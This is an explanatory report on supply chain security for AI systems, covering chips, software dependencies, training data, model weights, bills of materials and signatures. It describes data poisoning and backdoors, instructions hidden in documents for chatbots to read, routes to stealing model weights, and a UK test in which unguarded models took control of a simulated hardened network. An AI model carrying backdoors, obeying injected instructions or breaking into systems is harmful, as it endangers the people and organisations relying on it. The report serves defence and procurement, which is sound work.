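# Supply chain risk management requirements and safety and security standards for AI systems

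## What an AI supply chain is and what the rules on it require

An AI system's supply chain is everything used to build and run it: chips, data centres, software, training data, a trained model, and the companies and volunteers who provide them. Governments and large buyers now require developers, sellers and buyers to know where these parts come from, check them before use, guard the valuable ones against theft, and withhold some of them from certain customers. Some of these rules are laws with penalties, while others began as advice and became binding only when someone wrote them into a contract.

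### The layers, from chips to connected tools

Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. The agency signs one contract with one vendor, but the vendor probably made only a small part of the product.

Chips are the bottom layer of an AI supply chain. Large models run on accelerators, which are graphics processors or similar chips that do many calculations in parallel. Each chip depends on firmware and drivers, the low-level programs that connect it to the rest of the computer. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that agencies of eight countries issued in March 2026, lists those programs as additional points of attack. The chips are housed in a data centre, which the vendor most likely rents from a cloud company and shares with other tenants.

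The chips run a very large amount of other people's software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages of ready-made code they need to work. Those packages need others in turn, for a total of 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, most of which neither the agency nor the vendor will ever read.

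The model learns from training data, which consists of web pages, licensed text, and examples that people write or grade for training. The developer decides how much weight each source gets. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry paper, gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. In an attack called data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave. The attacker may not have to break into anything, because a page on the open web can end up in the next crawl. Someone with access to the training system could get a similar effect by changing the proportions without altering any documents.

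Training produces the base model, which consists mainly of its weights. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns in training. Weights matter so much to rule-writers because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model without having paid to train it. Weights are also hard to inspect. A reviewer can search an ordinary program for the harmful line of code, but a model's knowledge is spread across all its weights. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, may be spread across them too.

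The vendor can either pay for access to a base model that stays on the developer's servers or download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to take. NTIA, a US government agency, applies the "open-weight" label whether people download the weights from the internet or get them by some other public route. The strongest models come from frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. RAND considers a model frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models when it is built, so the threshold rises as models improve. A statute needs a more definite threshold, so SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, includes its own definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". According to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, these definitions cover a small group of developers with the most advanced and resource-intensive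 models.

Both choices have drawbacks. A hosted model can change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A vendor who tuned its instructions and filters to the old version is then using them with a model it never tested. A downloaded model stays the same, and its holder can run it anywhere. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, relied on this in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Safeguards on hosted frontier models hindered its analysis of the attacker's commands, so it used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own servers, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Attackers can also run downloaded models freely, because the developer cannot switch off or monitor a copy on someone else's machine.

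The vendor then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps the agency's past correspondence. The result is often a small add-on file that works reliably only with the exact version of the base model it was trained with. Hosting is the layer of servers, traffic managers and login checks that carries a claimant's question to the model and the answer back.

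The connected tools come last. The chatbot looks up passages in the agency's rule book, checks the status of a claim in a database, and passes questions and answers through filters. Each tool is a separate component and may have a different maker. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the chatbot will read, and these are more useful to the attacker the more the chatbot can do on its own. International guidance from May 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, therefore recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

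### What can come in and what can go out

The rules on this supply chain address the risk that something harmful enters through a supplier and the risk that something valuable reaches a thief, a smuggler or a customer legally barred from receiving it.

Two examples of the first danger in 2026 involved LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. In March, a group called TeamPCP exploited a weakness in Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's release system automatically installed the compromised scanner, and malicious code passed from it into two versions of the library, which were available for 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimates that about 2,500 organisations were affected, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), but CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed and did not count confirmed break-ins.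 Because the attack reached LiteLLM through a security scanner, it also shows that adding security tools does not always reduce risk.

The second compromise, in October, began with a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. LiteLLM removed the file but never cancelled the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that users downloaded the resulting malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

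Model files can also contain malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two of them contained a program for controlling the victim's computer, stored after the weights in a part of the file that the software that runs models does not read.

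Someone can copy a model's abilities without breaking in to steal its weights, by training another model on enough of its outputs. This is called distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that it was happening on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies attributed such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to six firms based in China.

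For the benefits agency's chatbot, the two dangers fall on the layers roughly as follows.

| Layer | What could come in | What could go out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tampered firmware or drivers | The chips themselves, through smuggling |
| Data centre | An intruder who arrives through another tenant | Computing time, for a barred customer |
| Software libraries | Malicious code in an update | Passwords and access keys |
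| Training data | Poisoned documents | Personal records, or a developer's training methods |
| Base model | A backdoor, or malware in the model file | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoned examples | Claimants' details that the model has memorised |
| Hosting | An unannounced change of model | The model's abilities, through distillation |
| Connected tools | Instructions hidden in a document | Case files within the chatbot's reach |

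One incident can fall under both columns. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was one of the companies affected by the March attack on LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, found only unconfirmed reports that the data included the AI companies' own datasets and project details, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained it. Meta paused its work with Mercor without waiting for confirmation, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The bad code came in at one supplier, but the possible loss was to companies further along the chain, whose own defences may have been sound.

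The two risks also give people different reasons to act. An agency that installs a poisoned library is harmed itself, so it has some motive to pay for checks. When a chip seller supplies a barred customer, or a developer loses its weights, much of the harm may fall on third parties. Buyers can therefore handle a good part of the incoming risk through their own contracts, but controlling the outgoing risk depends more on law.

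### Safety, security and supply chain risk management

Safety standards are meant to keep a system from causing harm, and security standards are meant to help it withstand adversaries. If the benefits chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she has no claim, that is a safety failure, even though nobody attacked it. It would be a security failure if a stranger got the chatbot to hand over her file by typing a clever request.

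The eight-country guidance treats low-quality data and poisoned data as related risks. Both can make a model give wrong answers, but the guidance notes that low-quality data involves no intentional attack. Only poisoning corresponds to anything in NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning. A buyer who tests only for attacks will miss low-quality data, and one who tests only average accuracy may miss a poisoned model that works normally until an input contains its trigger.

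Safety also depends on security. The filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions are often separate programs on the host's servers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them.

Safety standards vary enormously in the scale of harm they cover. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Examples include helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons. Wrong advice about benefits is very unlikely to reach that threshold, so the agency has to find its safety requirements elsewhere or write its own.

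Supply chain risk management is the work of finding, assessing and reducing the risks that come from an organisation's suppliers and components. The main American text on it is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), usually called SP 800-161. NIST, the US standards institute, published it and updated it in November 2024. According to its abstract, it is mainly about security, but the supplier practices it covers also affect the reliability, safety and quality of what an organisation buys. The agency would start by getting a list of the chatbot's suppliers and parts (an AI bill of materials, if the vendor can produce one) and deciding which of them could do the most damage.

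### Guidance, standards, contract terms and laws

These requirements reach people in four forms, and the forms differ in what happens to someone who ignores them.

Guidance is voluntary. The eight-country document recommends dozens of measures and leaves organisations to decide which to prioritise, and an agency that adopts none of them breaks no rule. A technical standard is also voluntary until something else makes it compulsory, but it states requirements precisely enough for an assessor to judge whether a company meets them. Customers may refuse to deal with a company that does not follow it.

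A contract term binds the parties that sign it. The same eight-country guidance suggests terms for AI suppliers, including limits on using the buyer's data for training, a right to audit, and continuity requirements. If the chatbot vendor breaks one of these terms, the agency can use whatever remedies the contract provides, such as ending the deal. Laws apply to everyone within their scope, even without their agreement. California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, even if they have no government customers.

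Guidance becomes binding when a law or contract requires people to follow it. SP 800-161 has no penalties of its own, unlike the European Union's cyber laws DORA and NIS2, according to Rescana, a company that sells risk-management services. But a statute, FISMA, and policy from the White House budget office require federal agencies to apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and SP 800-161 explains how to apply those controls to suppliers. Individual contracts can then extend the duty to companies. For example, OASIS+, a large federal contracting programme, requires its vendors to conform to SP 800-161, according to ComplianceForge's *What is NIST 800-161?*.

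This borrowing has two weaknesses. First, vague guidance stays vague when a contract cites it. If the guidance is to "consider" a measure, the vendor and agency can disagree in good faith about whether the vendor has conformed. Second, contracts may not cover the whole supply chain. The agency can bind its vendor, and the vendor can bind the subcontractors it pays, but open-source libraries usually come under licences that disclaim any warranty. There may be nobody in the chatbot's supply chain with a contract that obliges LiteLLM to cancel an exposed key.

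Most of these rules are older than the AI systems they now cover. According to Federal News Network (2021), federal practice on technology suppliers rested on FISMA (2002), a 2014 cybersecurity act, executive orders, budget-office guidance and NIST publications. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese makers, a forerunner of the exclusion orders that can now reach AI suppliers. In 2020 the breach of the software company SolarWinds gave foreign adversaries access to more than 200 organisations, including the US Treasury, and showed how far one trusted supplier's failure could spread. The software rules have since been extended to AI. FPF's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity* notes that FedRAMP, the federal security scheme for cloud services, now covers AI services, and that CMMC, the Defense Department's certification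 for contractors, covers vendors of model components. In 2025 the US communications industry's coordinating council extended its report on supplier threats to cover AI. The software rules assume that an outsider can sometimes check a program by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with what the supplier delivered. That assumption fails for trained models because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, two runs of the same training produce different weights, so a mismatch does not show that the supplier's model was altered.

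## Deciding what to protect and against whom

The benefits agency cannot check every layer of its chatbot with equal care, so the first step in writing or meeting a requirement is to decide which layers matter most. A threat assessment does this by listing what the organisation holds that someone would want to steal or spoil, who would want to, how they could do it, and how much they could spend. Without one, a requirement tends to become a list of good habits, such as strong passwords and prompt updates. Nobody can judge whether such a list is long enough unless they know which attacks it should stop.

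### Routes to the technology

A malicious actor can get advanced AI in at least seven ways, and a rule that blocks one often does nothing to block the others.

The most obvious way to obtain a model is to break into the developer's network and copy the weights. Technical security standards can address this by requiring developers to keep fewer copies, encrypt them and limit how fast data can leave their systems. RAND points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block. Customer checks and export licences do not prevent this kind of theft, because the thief bypasses the sales process.

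Insiders already have a login, so encryption does little against a researcher who holds the key or has taken a bribe. The requirements that can help are vetting, a second person's approval for sensitive operations, and software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them. Even these don't fully protect a model's architecture (the plan of its structure), which is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

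An attacker can also tamper with something the developer already plans to install, such as a chip, a library or a downloaded model. Rules on provenance and testing catch some of this tampering. An exclusion order keeps out suppliers that a government distrusts, but it would not have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, which came through an ordinary security scanner.

An organisation barred from buying advanced chips can train its own model if it smuggles in enough of them, without attacking a developer. Only export law and its enforcement can prevent this. Chip controls do much less against someone who has already stolen a model's weights, because running a model costs far less than training it. RAND cited a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimated that producing a thousand tokens, about 750 words, cost less than half a cent.

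A barred user can rent computing power over the internet from chips in a lawful data centre. A rule on shipping chips can miss this because no chip moves. Closing this route means requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but a convincing front company may still get through.

Distillation requires only one account, but usually involves many. Perfect protection of the weights would not prevent it, because the weights never leave the developer. Usage limits, monitoring and customer checks can slow it down.

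The last route is free download, and no security requirement can keep a model from attackers once its developer has published it. RAND leaves such models out of its scale because guarding a particular copy no longer has any value. Someone planning an attack will ignore a licence that forbids harmful uses. Only rules that apply before release, when the developer decides whether to publish, can make much difference.

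### RAND's attackers and security levels

The terms SL1 to SL5 come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. General security frameworks had been moving towards letting each organisation set its own goals. RAND thought this reasonable for a company that mainly risks its own money, but less so where the public would share the harm, because companies could reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. It therefore based its security levels on the attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, with one security level for each class.

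| Level | Attack it should withstand | Resources behind the attack | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
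| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
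| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, and methods years ahead of public knowledge | Complete network isolation except for production use, eight independent layers |

No security level guarantees protection. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the relevant attacks, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

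To decide which protections belong at which level, RAND compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a forgotten copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and pressure on people. RAND found real-world uses of the vast majority of the 38 routes.

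The experts then scored each route for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success against an average technology company with ordinary defences, and a 5 means more than 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 4 for crime syndicates. A defence usually first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks, so defences against bribery start at SL3. RAND used expert judgement to adjust the results, partly to provide backup where a single defence might fail.

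The scores understate the danger from attackers who keep trying. If a route has a 20% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year.

These levels concern theft of weights, so the attack list excludes data poisoning and most hidden instructions in documents. A supplier could meet SL3 and still deliver a poisoned model. RAND also says that the levels are not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but a contract that requires SL4 would rely on a part of the scale they disputed. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

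### What developers have promised and reached

Developers' public security commitments have been modest. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compared two developers' safety policies with RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. As RAND defines it, SL2 would not protect against a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. OpenAI's policy committed it to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo, who also led the RAND study, blames incentives, because some of the harm falls on third parties and developers that spend heavily on security fall behind rivals that don't.

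Developers' actual security may be better than they promise, but outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few advanced ones might have started on SL4. This was a personal estimate, and Thiergart noted that no developer says so publicly. Thiergart is also senior director of the SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a standard for the highest level and so has some interest in showing a gap. The estimate is nonetheless consistent with RAND's view in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force says that current best practice still falls short of SL5, and it expects AI to be automating AI research before any developer reaches that level.

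A more recent statement from OpenAI shows how hard such claims are to compare. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model crosses that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI said it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls to suit the deployment of a model with these capabilities. That may well be true, but a buyer or regulator cannot tell from the statement which of RAND's attackers the controls would stop.

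### The UK test of two OpenAI models

RAND measured attackers by the people, time and money they had. This made sense when an attack needed skilled people, but a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that these measures no longer reflect what an attacker can do.

AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI told each model to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and gave it no further guidance. Unlike earlier AISI tests, this one had no planted way in.

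GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best model had finished an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

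The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which might have blocked the task in public use. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' stronger protections, which did not work well in the simulation. Finally, the models in effect skipped part of the break-in because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials.

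For these reasons the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Results on real software and hardware are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the "elite" category.

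A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker would pay for five runs, and the lone professional's $10,000 would pay for 59. The Zero Energy test network did not match any of RAND's security levels, so the result does not show that $168 can defeat SL2. The network had some strong protections but lacked the basic incident response that even SL1 calls for. The result does undermine the use of a small budget as a sign of limited skill, because the model did original security research that RAND's scale normally associates with a more expensive team.

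RAND's method can accommodate some of this, because the scores reflect what was feasible in 2024 and RAND expected some of them to change. In the original table, finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw scores 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. If an amateur with a rented model now has more than a 20% chance of succeeding, RAND's rule would move the matching defences down to SL1. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and distillation but not finding unknown flaws.

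The change is also uneven, because a cheap model can take over much of a hacking team's work but can't intercept a country's communications or send an armed team into a data centre. The gaps between RAND's levels have therefore probably narrowed for attacks over a network and stayed much the same for physical ones. A drafter could allow for this by describing each attacker's likely AI tools alongside its staff and budget. The attackers' aims need less revision, because NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

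### Levels for three organisations

The levels below are example judgements for a frontier developer, a hospital that uses a hosted model, and a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model. Another assessor might set some levels a step higher or lower.

The frontier developer holds weights that a hostile state would badly want, perhaps those of a model near OpenAI's Critical threshold. Its threat assessment has to include state agencies, and possibly their top-priority operations. That would call for SL5, but a requirement that nobody can meet can lead to false claims of compliance or quiet waivers. It would be more useful to require at least SL3 for the weights immediately and SL4 by a fixed date, with work on SL5 starting now. If Thiergart's estimate is right, even SL3 would be difficult for some developers. They could start by cutting the number of people with access to the weights,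 although RAND's experts disagreed about whether reducing it to a few dozen was necessary or even feasible. SL2 would probably be enough for the payroll system, which does not need SL4.

The hospital needs to protect patient records, the accounts that connect it to the model, and its ability to keep treating people when the service fails. It can use RAND's classes of attacker, but it has to adapt the protections because many of them concern model weights, which the hospital does not have. Criminals are the most likely attackers, and they may not target the hospital deliberately. RAND cites reports that WannaCry, ransomware that spread indiscriminately, hit 40% of health care organisations. SL2 is a sensible level for the hospital's systems in general. The records that the model can search need SL3, because many employees can open them and SL2 does not account for insiders.

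The hospital should also ask the model's host to protect stored questions and answers to the same standard. RAND's SL3 includes a similar rule that suppliers' security should match the organisation's own. These measures don't address the risk of the model giving a doctor bad advice when no attacker is involved, so the hospital needs separate safety tests.

The small firm can leave the secrecy of its base model out of the assessment, since anyone can download the same file. It should check that its own copy is genuine and guard its customers' data, its training examples and its cloud keys. SL2 is a better target than SL1 for the data and keys, even for a company with no security staff. RAND considers SL1 unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers, and the second LiteLLM compromise, in October and separate from the one in March, showed how quickly criminals can try out stolen keys.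 The firm can buy most of SL2 from a good cloud provider, but it will have to pay for outside reviews and someone on call.

The security level the small firm needs also depends on its customers. If it fine-tunes a model on the hospital's records, those records need SL3 wherever they are, and meeting that level may cost more than the contract is worth. The firm could decline the work or train the model inside the hospital's systems. It would also need a higher level if fine-tuning gave the model a dangerous ability that the public version lacks, because the new weights would then be worth stealing.

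### Proportionate tiers and how quickly they date

The main argument for tiers is the cost of high security. RAND says the effort rises significantly from level to level and some SL5 measures could take years to implement. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. A single high standard would put small firms out of business, while a single low one would leave frontier weights open to crime syndicates. Tiers also make it easier for a regulator to give a company specific requirements.

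The objection is that whoever sets a tier looks at today's models and attackers, but the requirement stays in force for years. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a two-year contract, the slower rate means an eightfold increase and the faster one about 34-fold. AISI calls this kind of measure an inexact predictor, but even the slower rate would leave a two-year-old assessment badly out of date.

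Today's safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to the OpenAI model's may appear in 2027. Attackers could run those models without a host's filters.

Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. This seems much better than waiting, and it spares developers some of the cost if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. But it depends on someone noticing the danger in time, because a developer could not take back weights stolen during those three to six months.

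The level of protection a model needs can also fall. In 2025, open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber ability by six to ten months, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping an older one secret matters much less, and its developer could reasonably spend the money on protecting newer weights.

A requirement can allow levels to rise or fall by giving each one an expiry date and triggering a new assessment whenever a much stronger model appears. Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This advice suggests that levels should expire after about a year at most.

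## Recording and checking the data, models and software that go into a system

Once the benefits agency has decided which parts of its chatbot matter most, it has to find out what those parts are and whether anyone has tampered with them. The usual steps, in order, are to list the components, record where each came from, verify signatures and hashes, scan the files, test how the model behaves, and watch for changes. Most of these steps come from ordinary software security and work about as well for AI software as for other software. They work less well for training data and models, because no available test can rule out a backdoor.

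### Listing the components

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components in a format that other programs can read. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued the current baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026 with partners in 13 other countries. It has 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with what tool. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence and relationship to other components.

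The 2021 edition called for only the packages that a program uses directly. The new edition also calls for the packages that those depend on, at any depth. This matters for AI because the 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured depend indirectly on thousands of packages, any of which could contain malicious code.

CISA's baseline applies to AI systems but adds no fields for them. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published a list of 50 fields for AI systems, grouped into seven clusters. Some of the fields repeat CISA's. The table shows a selection filled in for the agency's chatbot, assuming the vendor fine-tuned an open-weight model. The entries are invented, but LiteLLM 1.82.7 is a real release.

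| Cluster | Field | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, timestamp, signature | The vendor; 24 March 2026; signed with the vendor's key |
| System | Name and version | Claims Assistant 2.3 |
| System | Components | One language model, a rule-book search index, a claims-database connector, two filters |
| System | Data flow | Question to input filter to model; model to rule book and claims database; answer through output filter |
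| System | Data usage | Vendor keeps conversations for 30 days and does not train on them |
| Models | Producer and version | Name of the base model's developer; exact release number |
| Models | Description, including lineage | Base model plus an add-on file that the vendor trained in February 2026 |
| Models | Hash value and algorithm | One SHA-256 value for the base weights and one for the add-on file |
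| Datasets | Provenance of pre-training data | Unknown; the developer discloses only "web and licensed text" |
| Datasets | Provenance of fine-tuning data | 12,000 past letters from the agency, with names removed |
| Datasets | Sensitivity | Income and health details |
| Infrastructure | Software | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 213 other packages, each with its version |
| Infrastructure | Hardware | Withheld by the cloud company |
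| Security | Controls | Staff login checks, encryption, filters for hostile prompts |
| Security | Known vulnerabilities | Link to the vendor's security notices |
| Performance | Security metrics | Share of 400 test attacks that the filters blocked |

CISA wants whoever writes a list to separate "unknown" information from information they are withholding. This helps the agency because it can press a vendor for something withheld, but if the vendor does not know what is in the pre-training data, only the model's developer can help. A vendor that used a hosted model would also have to enter "unknown" for the hash, because it would never have the model file.

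The G7 fields contain little information about what an AI system is allowed to do. The working group considered a field for autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may cover the subject in safety rules. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) examined 13 open-source AI agents against 14 categories of risk, such as missing human approval and excessive access. The fields of a typical AI bill of materials exposed 20.9% of the risk categories that applied, and those of an ordinary SBOM exposed 10.5%. Their own format exposed 100%, but they designed both the format and the test. The chatbot's list, for example, includes a claims-database connector but doesn't show whether the chatbot can change a claim. The agency could ask for two more columns, one for what each tool can read or alter and one for the actions that need a person's approval.

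### Formats and official minimum contents

Almost everyone who exchanges these lists uses SPDX or CycloneDX. Both are open international standards whose recent versions have sections for models and datasets. The agency should accept either, as CISA advises, but specify a minimum version because older versions may have no standard place for AI information. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), sets the minimum at CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1.

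Organisations can also add their own fields. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extended CycloneDX for research centres that handle sensitive data, adding fields such as access conditions on training data and methods for protecting privacy in results. Custom fields suit a specialised buyer, but other organisations' tools may ignore them.

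| Document | Applies to | Minimum contents | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, July 2026 | All software, including AI | 17 fields, covering indirect dependencies | Guidance |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, May 2026 | AI systems | 50 fields in seven clusters | Voluntary |
| BSI, August 2025 | Software | Sets minimum versions of SPDX and CycloneDX | Technical guideline |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements | An SBOM in the technical documentation | Law |

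A vendor in Europe may therefore be legally required to produce an ordinary SBOM while the AI fields remain optional. The G7 group notes that laws or standards in some countries may already cover some of these fields or be expected to. Where they do not, the agency will probably get the fields only if it asks for them in its contract.

### What a signature proves

A hash is a short string that a standard algorithm calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model produces a different hash, so two people can tell whether they have the same file by comparing a few dozen characters. A signature also shows who released the file. For a downloaded model it works like this:

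1. The developer calculates the hash of the model file.
2. The developer combines the hash with a private key, which nobody else should have, to produce a signature.
3. The vendor downloads the file and the signature, and calculates the hash again from its own copy.
4. The vendor uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

If a file's signature check succeeds, someone with the developer's private key signed that exact file, and nobody has changed it since. A hash without a signature gives less assurance, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash printed next to it.

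A signature check does not show that the file was safe when the developer signed it. The eight-country guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published and has since updated, warns that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. If poisoned web pages gave a model a backdoor during training, the developer would sign the model in good faith and every copy would pass the check. A file signed with a stolen key would also pass.

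Provenance records can show more of a file's history. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign a statement of how they made each model, covering the datasets, training code, software environment, main settings, hardware and logs. The statement would include the model's hash, so nobody could pass it off as the record of a different file. Users would still have to trust the developer to be truthful, because a developer can validly sign a false list of datasets.

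The March attack on LiteLLM shows where such records could help. The attackers uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, bypassing the project's official release process, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Checking the download against the hash on PyPI would not have exposed the attack, because the two would have matched. Users might have blocked the malicious versions by accepting only packages with a signed record from the official process, if LiteLLM had issued such records. LiteLLM said that customers who ran its official Docker image, which bundles fixed versions of its components, were not affected.

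### Scanning, testing and watching for changes

Tan and colleagues build these checks into a gate that every outside file must pass before entering a trusted system. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reason. If the chatbot vendor wanted to try a model that a stranger had posted on Hugging Face, the gate would first check the file format. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands that run as soon as someone loads the file, while others, such as safetensors, are designed to hold only data. The eight-country guidance recommends non-executable formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant drawbacks, so a format rule is one of the least burdensome requirements a buyer can set.

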